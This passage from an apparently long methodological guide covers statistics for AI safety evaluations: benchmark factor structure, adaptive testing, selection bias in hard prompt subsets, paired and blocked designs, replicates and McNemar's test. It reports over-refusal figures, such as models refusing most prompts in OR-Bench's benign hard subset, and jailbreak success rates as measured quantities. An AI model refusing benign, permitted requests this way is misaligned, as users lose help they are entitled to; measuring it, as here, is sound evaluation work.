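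The study also tested whether one ability could summarise all eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks in each group:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they judge responses |
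|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity score and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of stock phrases |

It is less certain that there are three factors than that there is more than one, since some of the statistical criteria favoured two. The last column also shows that the groups line up exactly with the type of judge, so some of what the benchmarks in a group share may come from how they score responses and not from a trait of the models.

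Either way, the finding rules out a single difficulty scale for all safety prompts, because difficulty is a position on an ability scale and a model can be high on one scale and low on another. The clearest case is OR-Bench-Hard, where the prompts are benign and strictness counts against a model, so they can't be ranked from easy to hard together with HarmBench's harmful prompts. Evaluators should grade the difficulty of harmful and benign prompts separately. They also can't assume that prompts with the same label share a scale, because the five benchmarks the study lists as tests of harm refusal ended up on three different factors.

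### Adaptive tests

Once the prompts have calibrated difficulties, models can receive different prompts and still get comparable scores. An adaptive test uses this to choose prompts for each model as it goes along:

1. Start with an average ability estimate, θ = 0.
2. Choose the unused prompt that would be most informative at the current estimate.
3. Send it, judge the response and update the estimate.
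4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

A prompt's information is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of responding safely. It is highest when P is 0.5. For a model with θ = 1, the two prompts in the earlier example have information of 0.56 and 0.06, so the first provides about nine times as much as the second. Choosing prompts for their information means giving harder prompts to a model that keeps responding safely and easier ones to a model that keeps failing. The comparison uses the final estimates of θ because the raw pass rates come from very different prompts.

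Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen prompts could estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmark. A random sample of ten is just as small, but adaptive selection lowered the error by 18% to 34%. An evaluator would get roughly the same improvement by increasing the random sample from 10 prompts to between 15 and 23. With 50 prompts, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

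In a June 2026 study, Spagliardi and colleagues measured how many prompts it takes to reproduce a full benchmark's ranking of ten models not used in calibration, with a target rank correlation of 0.90. On AIR-Bench 2024, the adaptive test reached the target with six of the 5,694 prompts, or 99.9% fewer. On every benchmark where it reached the target, it used at least 80% fewer prompts than the full set. On HarmBench, however, random prompts did just as well. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, random selection reached the target with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test still had not reached it with 3,000.

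A rank correlation of 0.90 also gives little assurance that a short test will order two similar models correctly. If the test ranked ten models but swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, it would get all five of those close comparisons wrong and still have a rank correlation of 0.94.

Another drawback of adaptive testing here is that it gives up pairing. It compares models using fitted difficulties, which come from other models, rather than their responses to the same prompts. If different prompts are hard for a new model, its estimate will be off. A fixed short test preserves pairing because the evaluator uses the calibration to choose one informative set of prompts and sends it to every model. Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80% to 99.8% for such fixed sets, again excluding benchmarks where random selection did as well or better.

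Both methods require calibration first, so they suit benchmarks that evaluators will reuse many times. Spagliardi and colleagues' advice for one-off evaluations applies to a single comparison of two models, where running the full benchmark may be simpler.

### Why the tested models' own results can't define the blocks

Labeling prompts "hard" because a model failed them in a test, and then comparing models on those same prompts, gives misleading results.

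The first is regression to the mean. In the earlier example, model A's jailbreak rates are 15%, 40% and 65% on easy, medium and hard prompts, and model B's are 10 points lower in each group. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts on which A's response was a breach, A's rate on them is 100% by construction, while B's is about 40%. The measured gap is then about 60 points instead of the true 10. Some of these prompts were kept because they are hard, and others because A happened to fail on that attempt. If the evaluator sends them all to A again, A's rate falls to about 50% and the gap returns to 10 points.

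Fresh responses solve the problem in that example only because the same prompts are hard for both models. The second problem arises when each model has its own weaknesses. Suppose A has a 50% chance of a breach and B has a 10% chance on half the prompts, and the rates are reversed on the other half. Both models have an overall rate of 30%. The prompts on which A failed come mostly from the first half, so in fresh responses to those prompts, A's rate is 43% and B's is 17%. A looks 27 points worse even though the models are equally safe overall, and collecting more responses to the same prompts won't change that.

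Grouping prompts by how many of the two models failed is no better. The models can't differ on prompts that both failed or both passed, so the entire gap comes from prompts that exactly one model failed. The overall difference in a paired design is still correct, but the breakdown by difficulty is meaningless.

This kind of selection can affect real benchmarks such as OR-Bench. Besides the full set of 80,000 benign prompts, Cui and colleagues released a hard subset of about 1,000, drawn from prompts that at least three of the newest or largest models had refused. They name six models as examples of those they used for selection, including Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, and report results on the subset for the same six.

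| Model | Refusal rate, full set | Refusal rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B (helped select) | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (helped select) | 10.1% | 91.0% |

Llama 2 70B refused the least of its family on the full set and the most on the hard subset, which Cui and colleagues say may be due to how they built the subset. The reversal between the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus is much bigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused over three times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but far less often on the hard subset. Several of the models named as selectors rarely refused anything, so a prompt usually needed refusals from the stricter selectors to be included. The subset therefore consists largely of prompts that Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro refuse,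 and each refused at least 88% of it. Cui and colleagues caution that the full set is a better guide to normal use.

Prompt selection can also favour a model. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro vote on whether each of the 80,000 prompts was benign, and they warn that this could bias the results for these three model families. A model that considers a prompt safe is presumably more willing to answer it, so the vote may have removed prompts that these models would have refused. Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused 88% of the hard subset, so any such advantage can be much smaller than the effect of selecting prompts that models refused.

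The same thing happens outside safety testing. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied language tests that developers had made harder by using a model as the adversary. In smaller experiments on two datasets whose questions people had written to defeat a particular model, stronger adversaries lowered all models' scores, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

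Pilot models should therefore come from outside the comparison, and preferably from several developers. If they all come from model A's family, the "hard" block will contain prompts that exploit that family's particular weaknesses, and A will look unusually bad on that block. This doesn't bias the overall comparison if the blocks are weighted by their shares of the prompt pool, but it does if the evaluator drops the easy prompts and tests only on the hard ones.

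### How many blocks, and how wide?

Using more blocks makes the prompts within each block more similar in difficulty, but the benefit of adding blocks shrinks quickly. If the prompts' difficulties are spread evenly along a scale and the evaluator cuts it into k blocks of equal width, the variance in difficulty within blocks is 1/k² of the original, assuming the prompts are graded perfectly. If the grades capture only 60% of the variance in difficulty, the other 40% remains however many blocks the evaluator uses, and the share left within blocks is 0.4 + 0.6/k².

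| Number of blocks | Variance left, perfect grades | Variance left, grades that capture 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 11% | 47% |
| 5 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 1% | 41% |

With realistic grades, three to five blocks achieve nearly all of the possible reduction, and better grades help more than extra blocks. A stratified design needs at least two prompts per model in every block, because variation within a block can't be estimated from one result, so 30 prompts per model allow at most 15 blocks. Reporting separate rates for each block requires far more prompts per block, which is another reason to use few blocks.

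Blocks don't have to contain equal numbers of prompts. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods sorts prompts into quarters by difficulty and picks from each in turn, which guarantees a spread, but quarters work badly when most prompts have the same grade. In the Do-Not-Answer data, about four fifths of the prompts drew no harmful response from any of the six models, so the boundaries between the lowest three quarters would be arbitrary. It makes more sense to put those prompts into one large block and divide the rest into two or three smaller ones. The evaluator can then draw extra prompts from the smaller blocks, where the models are more likely to differ.

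The test still needs some prompts from the wide block, because six models' safe responses don't guarantee that a seventh will respond safely. A safety evaluation ought to catch a new model that fails where all the others passed.

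## How much precision do pairing and blocking gain?

Evaluators usually measure precision by the variance of the estimated rate difference, which describes how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the whole test with new prompts and responses. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

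### Two sources of variance

Each response scores 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, so the variance of a single score is p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall jailbreak rate. In the running example, model A's rate of 40% gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and model B's rate of 30% gives a variance of 0.21.

This variance has two parts:

Var(score) = Var(x) + W

Here x is again the model's average score on a prompt, so Var(x) is the variance between prompts. W is the mean within-prompt variance, which is the average of x(1 − x) over all prompts. It comes from random variation between responses to the same prompt.

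| Model | Between prompts, Var(x) | Between responses, W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15%, 40%, 65%) | 0.042 | 0.198 | 0.240 |
| B (5%, 30%, 55%) | 0.042 | 0.168 | 0.210 |

In an unblocked design, the two models' samples of n prompts are independent, so their variances add:

Unpaired variance = (Var A + Var B)/n = 0.45/n

In a paired design, subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty that the models share:

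Paired variance = (Var A + Var B − 2Cov)/n

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two models' scores move together from prompt to prompt. Because the two models' luck is independent, the covariance comes entirely from x. B's rate is 10 points below A's on every prompt, so the covariance equals Var(x), or 0.042. The paired variance is therefore (0.45 − 0.083)/n = 0.367/n.

The relative efficiency is the unpaired variance divided by the paired one, 0.45/0.367 = 1.23, so an unpaired test needs 23% more prompts per model to be equally precise. With 300 prompts per model, pairing narrows the confidence interval from ±7.6 to ±6.9 percentage points. An evaluator who sends both models the same prompts but uses the unpaired formula reports an interval 11% too wide.

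The same numbers follow from the discordant pairs, those in which the two models' outcomes differ. Standard tests for paired yes-or-no data also use these pairs. If the evaluator matched A's responses with B's at random, 46% of pairs would be discordant. On shared prompts, about 37.7% are. The variance of one difference is the discordant share minus the squared gap between the models' rates, which is 0.46 − 0.01 = 0.45 for random matching and 0.377 − 0.01 = 0.367 for shared prompts.

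Pairing removes all the variation in difficulty but gains only 23% in precision, because luck accounts for 0.367 of the original variance of 0.45 and pairing doesn't reduce that part.

### Replicates and sample size

Replicates can. If the evaluator collects K responses per prompt from each model and averages them, the variance from luck falls by a factor of K:

Unpaired variance = [Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) + (W_A + W_B)/K]/n

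Paired variance = [Var(δ) + (W_A + W_B)/K]/n

δ (delta) is the difference between the two models' true rates on a prompt. In the running example it is always 10 points, so Var(δ) is zero. On real prompts the difference varies, which statisticians call block-by-treatment interaction.

With K = 5, the unpaired variance is 0.157/n and the paired variance is 0.073/n. The relative efficiency rises from 1.23 to 2.14 because pairing removes the differences between prompts, which now make up more than half of the unpaired variance.

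To turn variances into sample sizes, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap g worth detecting, the significance level and the power (the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists). Miller's formula for 80% power at the 5% level comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/g² = 7.85 × V/g²

where V is the variance before division by n. For a gap of 10 points, g is 0.10.

| Design | V | Prompts per model | Responses per model |
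|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, K = 1 | 0.450 | 354 | 354 |
| Paired, K = 1 | 0.367 | 288 | 288 |
| Unpaired, K = 5 | 0.157 | 123 | 615 |
| Paired, K = 5 | 0.073 | 58 | 290 |

The unpaired test with one response per prompt also needs 708 different prompts, since the models don't share any. Adding replicates to an unpaired test is inefficient if responses are the main cost. With five responses per prompt, the test needs 615 responses per model instead of 354, because extra answers to one prompt provide no information about other prompts.

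The two paired tests need almost the same number of responses, but only because δ never varies. Suppose instead that Var(δ) is 0.02, which means that the gap typically strays about 14 points from its average, and that W stays the same. One response per prompt then requires 304 prompts. Five responses require 74 prompts and 370 responses per model, which is 22% more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a prompt costs. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as c judged responses, the cheapest number of replicates is roughly

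K = √[c(W_A + W_B)/(2Var(δ))]

With these variances, K should be about 10 if a prompt costs as much as ten responses, and about 3 if it costs as much as one response. If the evaluator already has plenty of prompts, K should be 1.

Small gaps take many prompts to detect under every design, because n grows with 1/g². Detecting a gap of 3 points instead of 10 takes about eleven times as many prompts, or roughly 3,200 for the paired test with one response.

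All these figures are for independent prompts. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when he allowed for questions that shared a passage as when he treated all questions as independent.

The gain from pairing also depends on how widely difficulty varies. If A's jailbreak rate is 10% on half the prompts and 90% on the other half, and B's rates are 0% and 80%, the overall gap is still 10 points. But most outcomes are now nearly certain for a given prompt, so chance matters less. The unpaired variance is 0.49/n and the paired variance is 0.17/n, which gives a relative efficiency of 2.88 with one response per prompt. The unpaired test needs 385 prompts per model, and the paired test needs 134.

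### How close stratifying comes to pairing

A stratified design keeps the differences within difficulty groups, so its variance is

Stratified variance = [within-group Var(x_A) + within-group Var(x_B) + (W_A + W_B)/K]/n

assuming that each group gets its proper share of the prompts. In the running example, all easy prompts are equally easy and all hard ones equally hard. The within-group terms are zero, and the stratified variance is 0.367/n, exactly as for pairing.

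Real groups are never that uniform. If half of the variance in difficulty stays inside the groups, as it roughly does with three blocks and realistic grades, the stratified variance is 0.408/n and the relative efficiency falls to 1.10. The evaluator needs 321 prompts per model, compared with 288 for pairing. With five responses per prompt, stratifying takes 91 prompts per model and pairing takes 58, which is a larger relative difference. When the models differ by the same amount on every prompt, stratifying therefore matches pairing only if the prompts within each group are equally difficult.

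Pairing and blocking also work well together. If the evaluator draws the shared prompts in fixed proportions from the difficulty groups, the sampling removes the part of Var(δ) that lies between groups, and pairing removes the rest of the variation due to shared difficulty.

### The classical formula

Textbooks on field trials estimate relative efficiency after the experiment, from the analysis of variance table. The University of Toronto's *Efficiency of RB design compared to CR design* derives the standard formula. With b blocks and t treatments, it is

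RE = [(b − 1)MSB + b(t − 1)MSE]/[(bt − 1)MSE]

MSB, the mean square for blocks, measures how much the blocks differ. MSE, the mean square error, measures the variation that remains after subtracting the block and treatment averages. The numerator reconstructs the total variation among the experimental units, which would have been the error variation without blocking.

With two models and one response each, MSB is half the variance of the two scores' sum, and MSE is half the variance of their difference. The running example gives an MSB of 0.267 and an MSE of 0.183. For 300 prompts,

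RE = (299 × 0.267 + 300 × 0.183)/(599 × 0.183) = 1.23

which agrees with the direct calculation. An evaluator who has run a complete block design can therefore work out from its results how much an unblocked one would have cost.

Relative efficiency varies widely across field and factory experiments. The University of New Hampshire's *Randomized Complete Block Designs (RCBD's)* works through a trial of four treatments on sheep from four ranches. The ranches differed so much that MSB was 192, while MSE was only 7.78. After a small-sample correction, the relative efficiency was 5.51, so an unblocked trial would have needed more than five times as many sheep. The formula gives about 1.5 for the penicillin experiment that Rocke uses, in which the blocks are five batches of raw material.

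Abou-el-Fittouh (2008), in *Relative Efficiency of the Randomized Complete Block Design*, expresses the result as a straight line in F, the ratio MSB/MSE. For two models and many prompts, the line is very nearly

RE = (1 + F)/2

Blocking improves precision when F exceeds 1, meaning that scores vary more between prompts than they would from leftover noise alone. In the running example, F is 1.45.

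### When blocking gains nothing, or loses

Shieh and Jan object in *The effectiveness of randomized complete block design* that the usual measure compares only the error variances, which don't fully describe how sensitive an experiment is. The measure omits degrees of freedom, among other things. Estimating an average for every block leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the error, so the test needs a slightly stricter threshold.

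In the University of New Hampshire notes, a design with three treatments and four blocks has six degrees of freedom for error, compared with nine without blocks. If the blocks do not differ, this loss makes a confidence interval about 8% wider. According to the notes, the error mean square would also be larger, but on average it would not be, because useless blocks remove variation in proportion to the degrees of freedom they use.

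The correction in the same notes multiplies the relative efficiency by

(f₁ + 1)(f₂ + 3)/[(f₁ + 3)(f₂ + 1)]

where f₁ and f₂ are the error degrees of freedom with and without blocks. For two models on ten prompts, these are 9 and 18, and the correction takes away 8%. For 300 prompts it takes away a third of one percent. Lost degrees of freedom are a real concern for a small experiment with human testers, but evaluators with hundreds of prompts can forget about them.

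Another concern is that uninformative blocks might reduce precision. Some statisticians had proved that blocking never hurts precision, while others had proved that it can. *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't* (Pashley and Miratrix, 2020) explains that both were right, because they assumed different ways of sampling the units and forming the blocks.

The stratified design can't increase the variance relative to separate random samples, provided that both models get equal numbers of prompts from every group. It reduces the variance by the sum of the two models' between-group variances in rate, divided by n, which is (0.042 + 0.042)/n in the running example. The reduction is zero if the groups are unrelated to difficulty.

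The guarantee no longer holds if the split of prompts between the models varies from group to group, for example if A gets 15 easy prompts and 5 hard ones while B gets 5 easy and 15 hard. Some responses then count for more than others in the weighted average, which adds noise. The guarantee also fails if the evaluator splits a fixed list of prompts between the models and wants a conclusion about that list alone. Pashley and Miratrix simulated eight small blocks of 10 to 20 fixed units each, with a fifth of every block receiving the treatment. Blocking raised the variance by about 7% in the worst case, where all blocks had the same average, and cut it by almost 92% in the best case. When the treated share varied between 10% and 30% from block to block, blocking raised the variance by 30% in the worst case and still cut it by about 90% in the best.

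With equal shares, it is hard to lose precision by blocking. In another simulation, blocks of similar units reduced the standard error to 8% of its unblocked value when the blocking variable strongly predicted the outcome. Mixing high and low units in every block raised the standard error by 10%. Units within a block should be similar, but Pashley and Miratrix report that people sometimes think the blocks should resemble one another.

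A paired design can also lose precision when the covariance between the two models' outcomes is negative. In the discussion of selected prompts, the two models had opposite weaknesses: A has a 50% chance of a breach on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, and B has the reverse. Their covariance is −0.04. The unpaired variance is 0.42/n and the paired variance is 0.50/n, so the relative efficiency is 0.84 and separate samples would have given a more precise estimate. Using the unpaired formula on the paired data would be worse still, because it would give a variance of 0.42/n instead of the correct 0.50/n and make the result look more certain than it is.

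The covariance between two models' refusals can be negative within part of a benchmark. On OR-Bench, Gemini 1.0 Pro refused far more of the benign prompts in the sexual category than in the illegal one, and Claude 3 Opus did the opposite. An evaluator who tested only those two categories could easily get a negative value. That would be surprising over a broad set of prompts, since some requests are more likely than others to be refused by almost any model.

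Pashley and Miratrix advise researchers not to be afraid of blocking, but not to bother blocking on variables that are unlikely to predict the outcome. The case for blocking is stronger for language models, since sending the same prompts to both models costs nothing extra.

### Evidence from capability tests

The most detailed work on these variances concerns tests of ability, where a score of 1 means a correct answer. The same formulas apply to refusals and breaches, but the measured values may differ.

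Miller works mostly with invented numbers. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and W 1/6. A second response per question then reduces the variance of a single model's score by a third, four responses reduce it by half, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the question-level averages of two such models have a correlation of 0.5, and luck plays no part, pairing reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by a third.

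Under those conditions, detecting a gap of 3 points with 80% power takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But that calculation assumes no variation between responses. With one sampled answer per question and W at 1/6 for each model, the same formula gives nearly 3,900 questions. In this example, raising the number of replicates, K, from 1 to 10 on a test of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

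Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate luck, since this can turn variation between responses into variation between questions, which replicates can't reduce. In the even-spread example on true-or-false questions, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The model's average rate may also change, which is the bigger objection for a safety test because users will encounter the model at the product's normal setting, not at temperature zero.

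Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, replaced the invented numbers with measurements from millions of question-level results. He compared every pair of models that had reasonably similar scores. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, he gives these typical values for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
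|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 12% |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging help about equally, and together they reduce the smallest detectable gap to between a sixth and a third of its original size. Using only one of them leaves a large source of noise in place.

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired variance with one answer per question is close to p(1 − p)/n for any pair of models. The unpaired variance for two models with similar scores is about 2p(1 − p)/n, so the relative efficiency of pairing is about 2, well above the 1.23 of the running example. The rule follows if the same questions are hard for both models, and if half of each model's variance lies between questions and half between answers to the same question. It fails on multiple-choice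 tests where models do little better than guessing, because their guesses don't agree.

In most paired comparisons, random variation in the models' answers contributed more noise than differences between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of that due to answers. On a software engineering test, the ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The same questions tend to be hard for closely related models, so pairing leaves mostly the random variation in answers, which sampling more answers per question can greatly reduce.

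Temperature also changes how much of the noise comes from each source. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, randomness in sampling answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, while differences between questions caused most of it at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Wang cautions that all his data come from tests of correctness. Safety tests differ in at least one important way, because they often produce rates near 0% or 100%.

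### Evidence from safety prompts

Larsen's study of refusal instability is the best available guide to W. It collected 20 responses per prompt from each of four small models (70,080 in all). With the study's three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. Reducing the labels to two lowers that share to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

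W can't be calculated from a flip rate alone, because a prompt with one odd response in twenty counts the same as one that splits evenly. But Larsen also reports the share of each prompt's 20 responses that carry its most common label. With partial compliance counted as compliance, that share averages 96.8%, so 3.2% of responses differ from the most common label for their prompt. This puts W at no more than about 0.034. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, which implies an average total variance of about 0.139 per response. At least three quarters of the variance therefore lies between prompts, and the rest is random variation among responses to the same prompt.

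In the running example luck makes up 81% of the variance, so the example probably understates what pairing can do on plain harmful requests like these. How much it does depends on r, the correlation between the two models' prompt-level rates. The table takes W = 0.034 and Var(x) = 0.105 for both models:

| Correlation r | Relative efficiency, K = 1 | Relative efficiency, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
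| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.78 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 12.6 |

Few measurements of r exist for safety prompts. The best come from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), who trained 150 one-billion-parameter models for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 25 recipes for the pretraining data, three random seeds per recipe, and two safety-training seeds for each pretrained model. The safety training was otherwise the same for every model. Each model answered the same jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the team correlated per-prompt non-refusal rates between models.

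Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. A different pretraining seed lowered it to 0.811, and a different data recipe to 0.779. A developer comparing two versions of a model from the same pretraining run can therefore expect a very large gain from pairing, especially with replicates. The gain is smaller for models from different runs, but still worthwhile.

These are small research models that share their safety training, and a non-refusal is not necessarily a breach. Commercial models from different companies have different safety training, so their correlations could well be lower. The literature reviewed here contains no published measurement of r for such a pair.

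There is indirect evidence, though. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*

A 2026 paper tested seven models on 6,000 prompts and found 1,535 harmful responses. The models tended to fail on the same prompts. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, whereas independent failures at the same overall rate would have been spread over nearly 1,400. The paper instead stresses how little the failures overlap, since all seven models failed on only 18 of the 509 prompts. From these counts, pairing would reduce the variance by at least a third, averaged over all pairs of the seven models, which is a relative efficiency of 1.5 or more with one response per prompt.

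Some of that agreement is between models in the same family. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no model from another family did, so pairing may gain less precision than average when the two models come from different companies.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) also found large differences between prompts, in a test of four models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its statistical model of attack success, prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.74, and the prompt explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, a prompt one standard deviation above average has almost six times the average prompt's odds of success.

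The choice of K, the number of responses per prompt, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Larsen recommends at least three, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of all 20 only 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three responses and 97.8% for ten. This is good advice for labeling individual prompts as safe or unsafe for a given model. A rate from single responses, however, is unbiased for the average over tries, and chance errors on different prompts largely cancel, so the 7.5% disagreement on individual prompts doesn't imply a 7.5-point error in the rate.

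For a rate difference, the variances in the table suggest that replicates are a weak substitute for new prompts. With r at 0.78, detecting a 10-point gap takes 90 shared prompts with one response each, 63 with two, or 47 with five, so the total number of responses per model rises from 90 to 126 to 235. Five replicates make sense if good prompts are scarce, but otherwise the money is better spent on more prompts.

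Replicates are most useful for prompts that a model answers inconsistently. In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed), while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. An evaluator could therefore send copyright requests several times and self-harm requests once, as long as each prompt's average counts equally in the final rate.

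A pilot with a few replicates can supply the variances for a particular pair of models, but the obvious calculation overstates Var(δ). In the running example with five responses per prompt, the observed gaps would have a variance of 0.073 across prompts even though the true gap never changes. Wang's correction has two steps:

1. For each model, average p̂(1 − p̂) over the prompts, where p̂ is the observed rate on a prompt, and multiply by K/(K − 1) to estimate W.
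2. Subtract (W_A + W_B)/K from the variance of the observed gaps to estimate Var(δ).

On MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimated variance was off by about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding prompts can't fix this because the same bias affects every prompt.

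## Which tests and intervals suit paired yes-or-no outcomes?

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 adversarial prompts to models A and B, collects one response to each, and gets these results:

| | B breached | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breached | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| A safe | 10 | 124 | 134 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A's jailbreak rate is 66/200 = 33% and B's is 50/200 = 25%, a difference of 8 percentage points. In the paired formula, the variance of one prompt's difference is the share of discordant prompts minus the squared rate difference, 0.18 − 0.0064 = 0.1736. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval of 2.2 to 13.8 points. The formula for two independent samples gives an interval of −0.9 to 16.9 points. Because that interval includes zero, an evaluator who used it would conclude that the models might be equally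 safe, although the data are fairly strong evidence that they aren't.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the discordant pairs lean to one side by more than chance would explain. If the two models have the same overall rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the 36 pairs should behave like 36 tosses of a fair coin. The statistic is

(26 − 10)²/(26 + 10) = 7.11

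and the probability of a value at least that large, if the rates are equal, is about 0.008.

The 164 concordant pairs drop out of the test because a prompt on which both models had the same outcome adds nothing to the difference between them, but they still count towards the rates. If both models had failed on 124 prompts and neither on 40, instead of the reverse, the rates would be 75% and 67%, with the same gap and the same p-value. If the evaluator added 1,800 prompts on which neither model failed, the statistic would still be 7.11, but the gap would shrink to 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 1.4. Because the p-value is the same in all these cases, evaluators should always report the rates and the interval with it.

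Paired outcomes can differ on many items even when the p-value is large. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Opus 5 on 18 items in which 7 verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other. Because these changes nearly canceled out, the count only went from 9 to 8, and the p-value was 1.

The version of the test above uses a chi-squared approximation, while the exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities, which gives p = 0.011 for the 200 prompts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, but it was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so the test misses real differences too often. The chi-squared version's rate exceeded 5% in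 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the chi-squared version or a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Here that gives 0.0113 − 0.0037 = 0.0076. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios they studied. They advise against the exact test and against the "continuity correction" that many textbooks add to the chi-squared version, because the correction makes it about as cautious as the exact test.

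Evaluators still often use the exact test. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) applied it to refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applied it to the same prompts with and without a prefix that claims legal authority. A significant result from the exact test is safe to believe, but a non-significant one is weaker evidence of no difference than it looks. The legal study used a one-sided version, which tests only whether the prefix increases refusals. This roughly halves the p-value when the effect is in the expected direction, but it can't detect a decrease, so evaluators should use it only if they fixed the direction before seeing the data.

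### Two odds ratios from one table

The table also gives two different odds ratios. Let a and b be the chances that A and B breach on a single prompt. The chance that only A does is a(1 − b), and the chance that only B does is b(1 − a). Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds ratio for that prompt. If this ratio is the same on every prompt, the discordant pairs give an estimate of 26/10 = 2.6, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 5.3.

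The overall rates give a much smaller number:

(66/134)/(50/150) = 1.48

with a paired interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. Neither is an error. They answer different questions, as an example with known rates shows:

| Prompts | A's rate | B's rate | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 9 |
| Harder half | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| All | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 5.4 |

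On every prompt, A's odds of a breach are nine times B's, but the odds ratio for the overall rates is 5.4. The two figures differ because odds rise increasingly fast as a rate approaches 100%, so averaging the rates before converting them to odds gives a different result from comparing odds prompt by prompt. Neither bias nor chance can explain the difference, because both models received the same prompts and the rates are exact.

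Statisticians call the odds ratio noncollapsible for this reason. According to *Making apples from oranges*, adjusting for anything that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio, even in an ideal randomised trial of any size. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* lists the rate difference as collapsible, and in the example it is 40 points in every row.

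Switching models multiplies the odds on a given prompt by 2.6. The odds ratio of 1.48 compares the models over the whole population of prompts, and *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* calls this kind population-averaged. Someone who compares an odds ratio from a paired analysis with one calculated from published rates can mistake the difference between the two kinds for a conflict between the results.

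Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on biology research prompts, reports an odds ratio of 45.5 and describes enzyme design as 45.5 times more likely to be refused than structure prediction. The refusal rates were 83.6% and 10.1%, so enzyme design was about 8 times as likely to be refused. The difference in refusal rates, in percentage points, avoids both problems and is the better headline figure for most comparisons.

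### Several models at once

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to k models that all receive the same prompts. It tests whether they all have the same rate:

Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²)/(kT − ΣR²)

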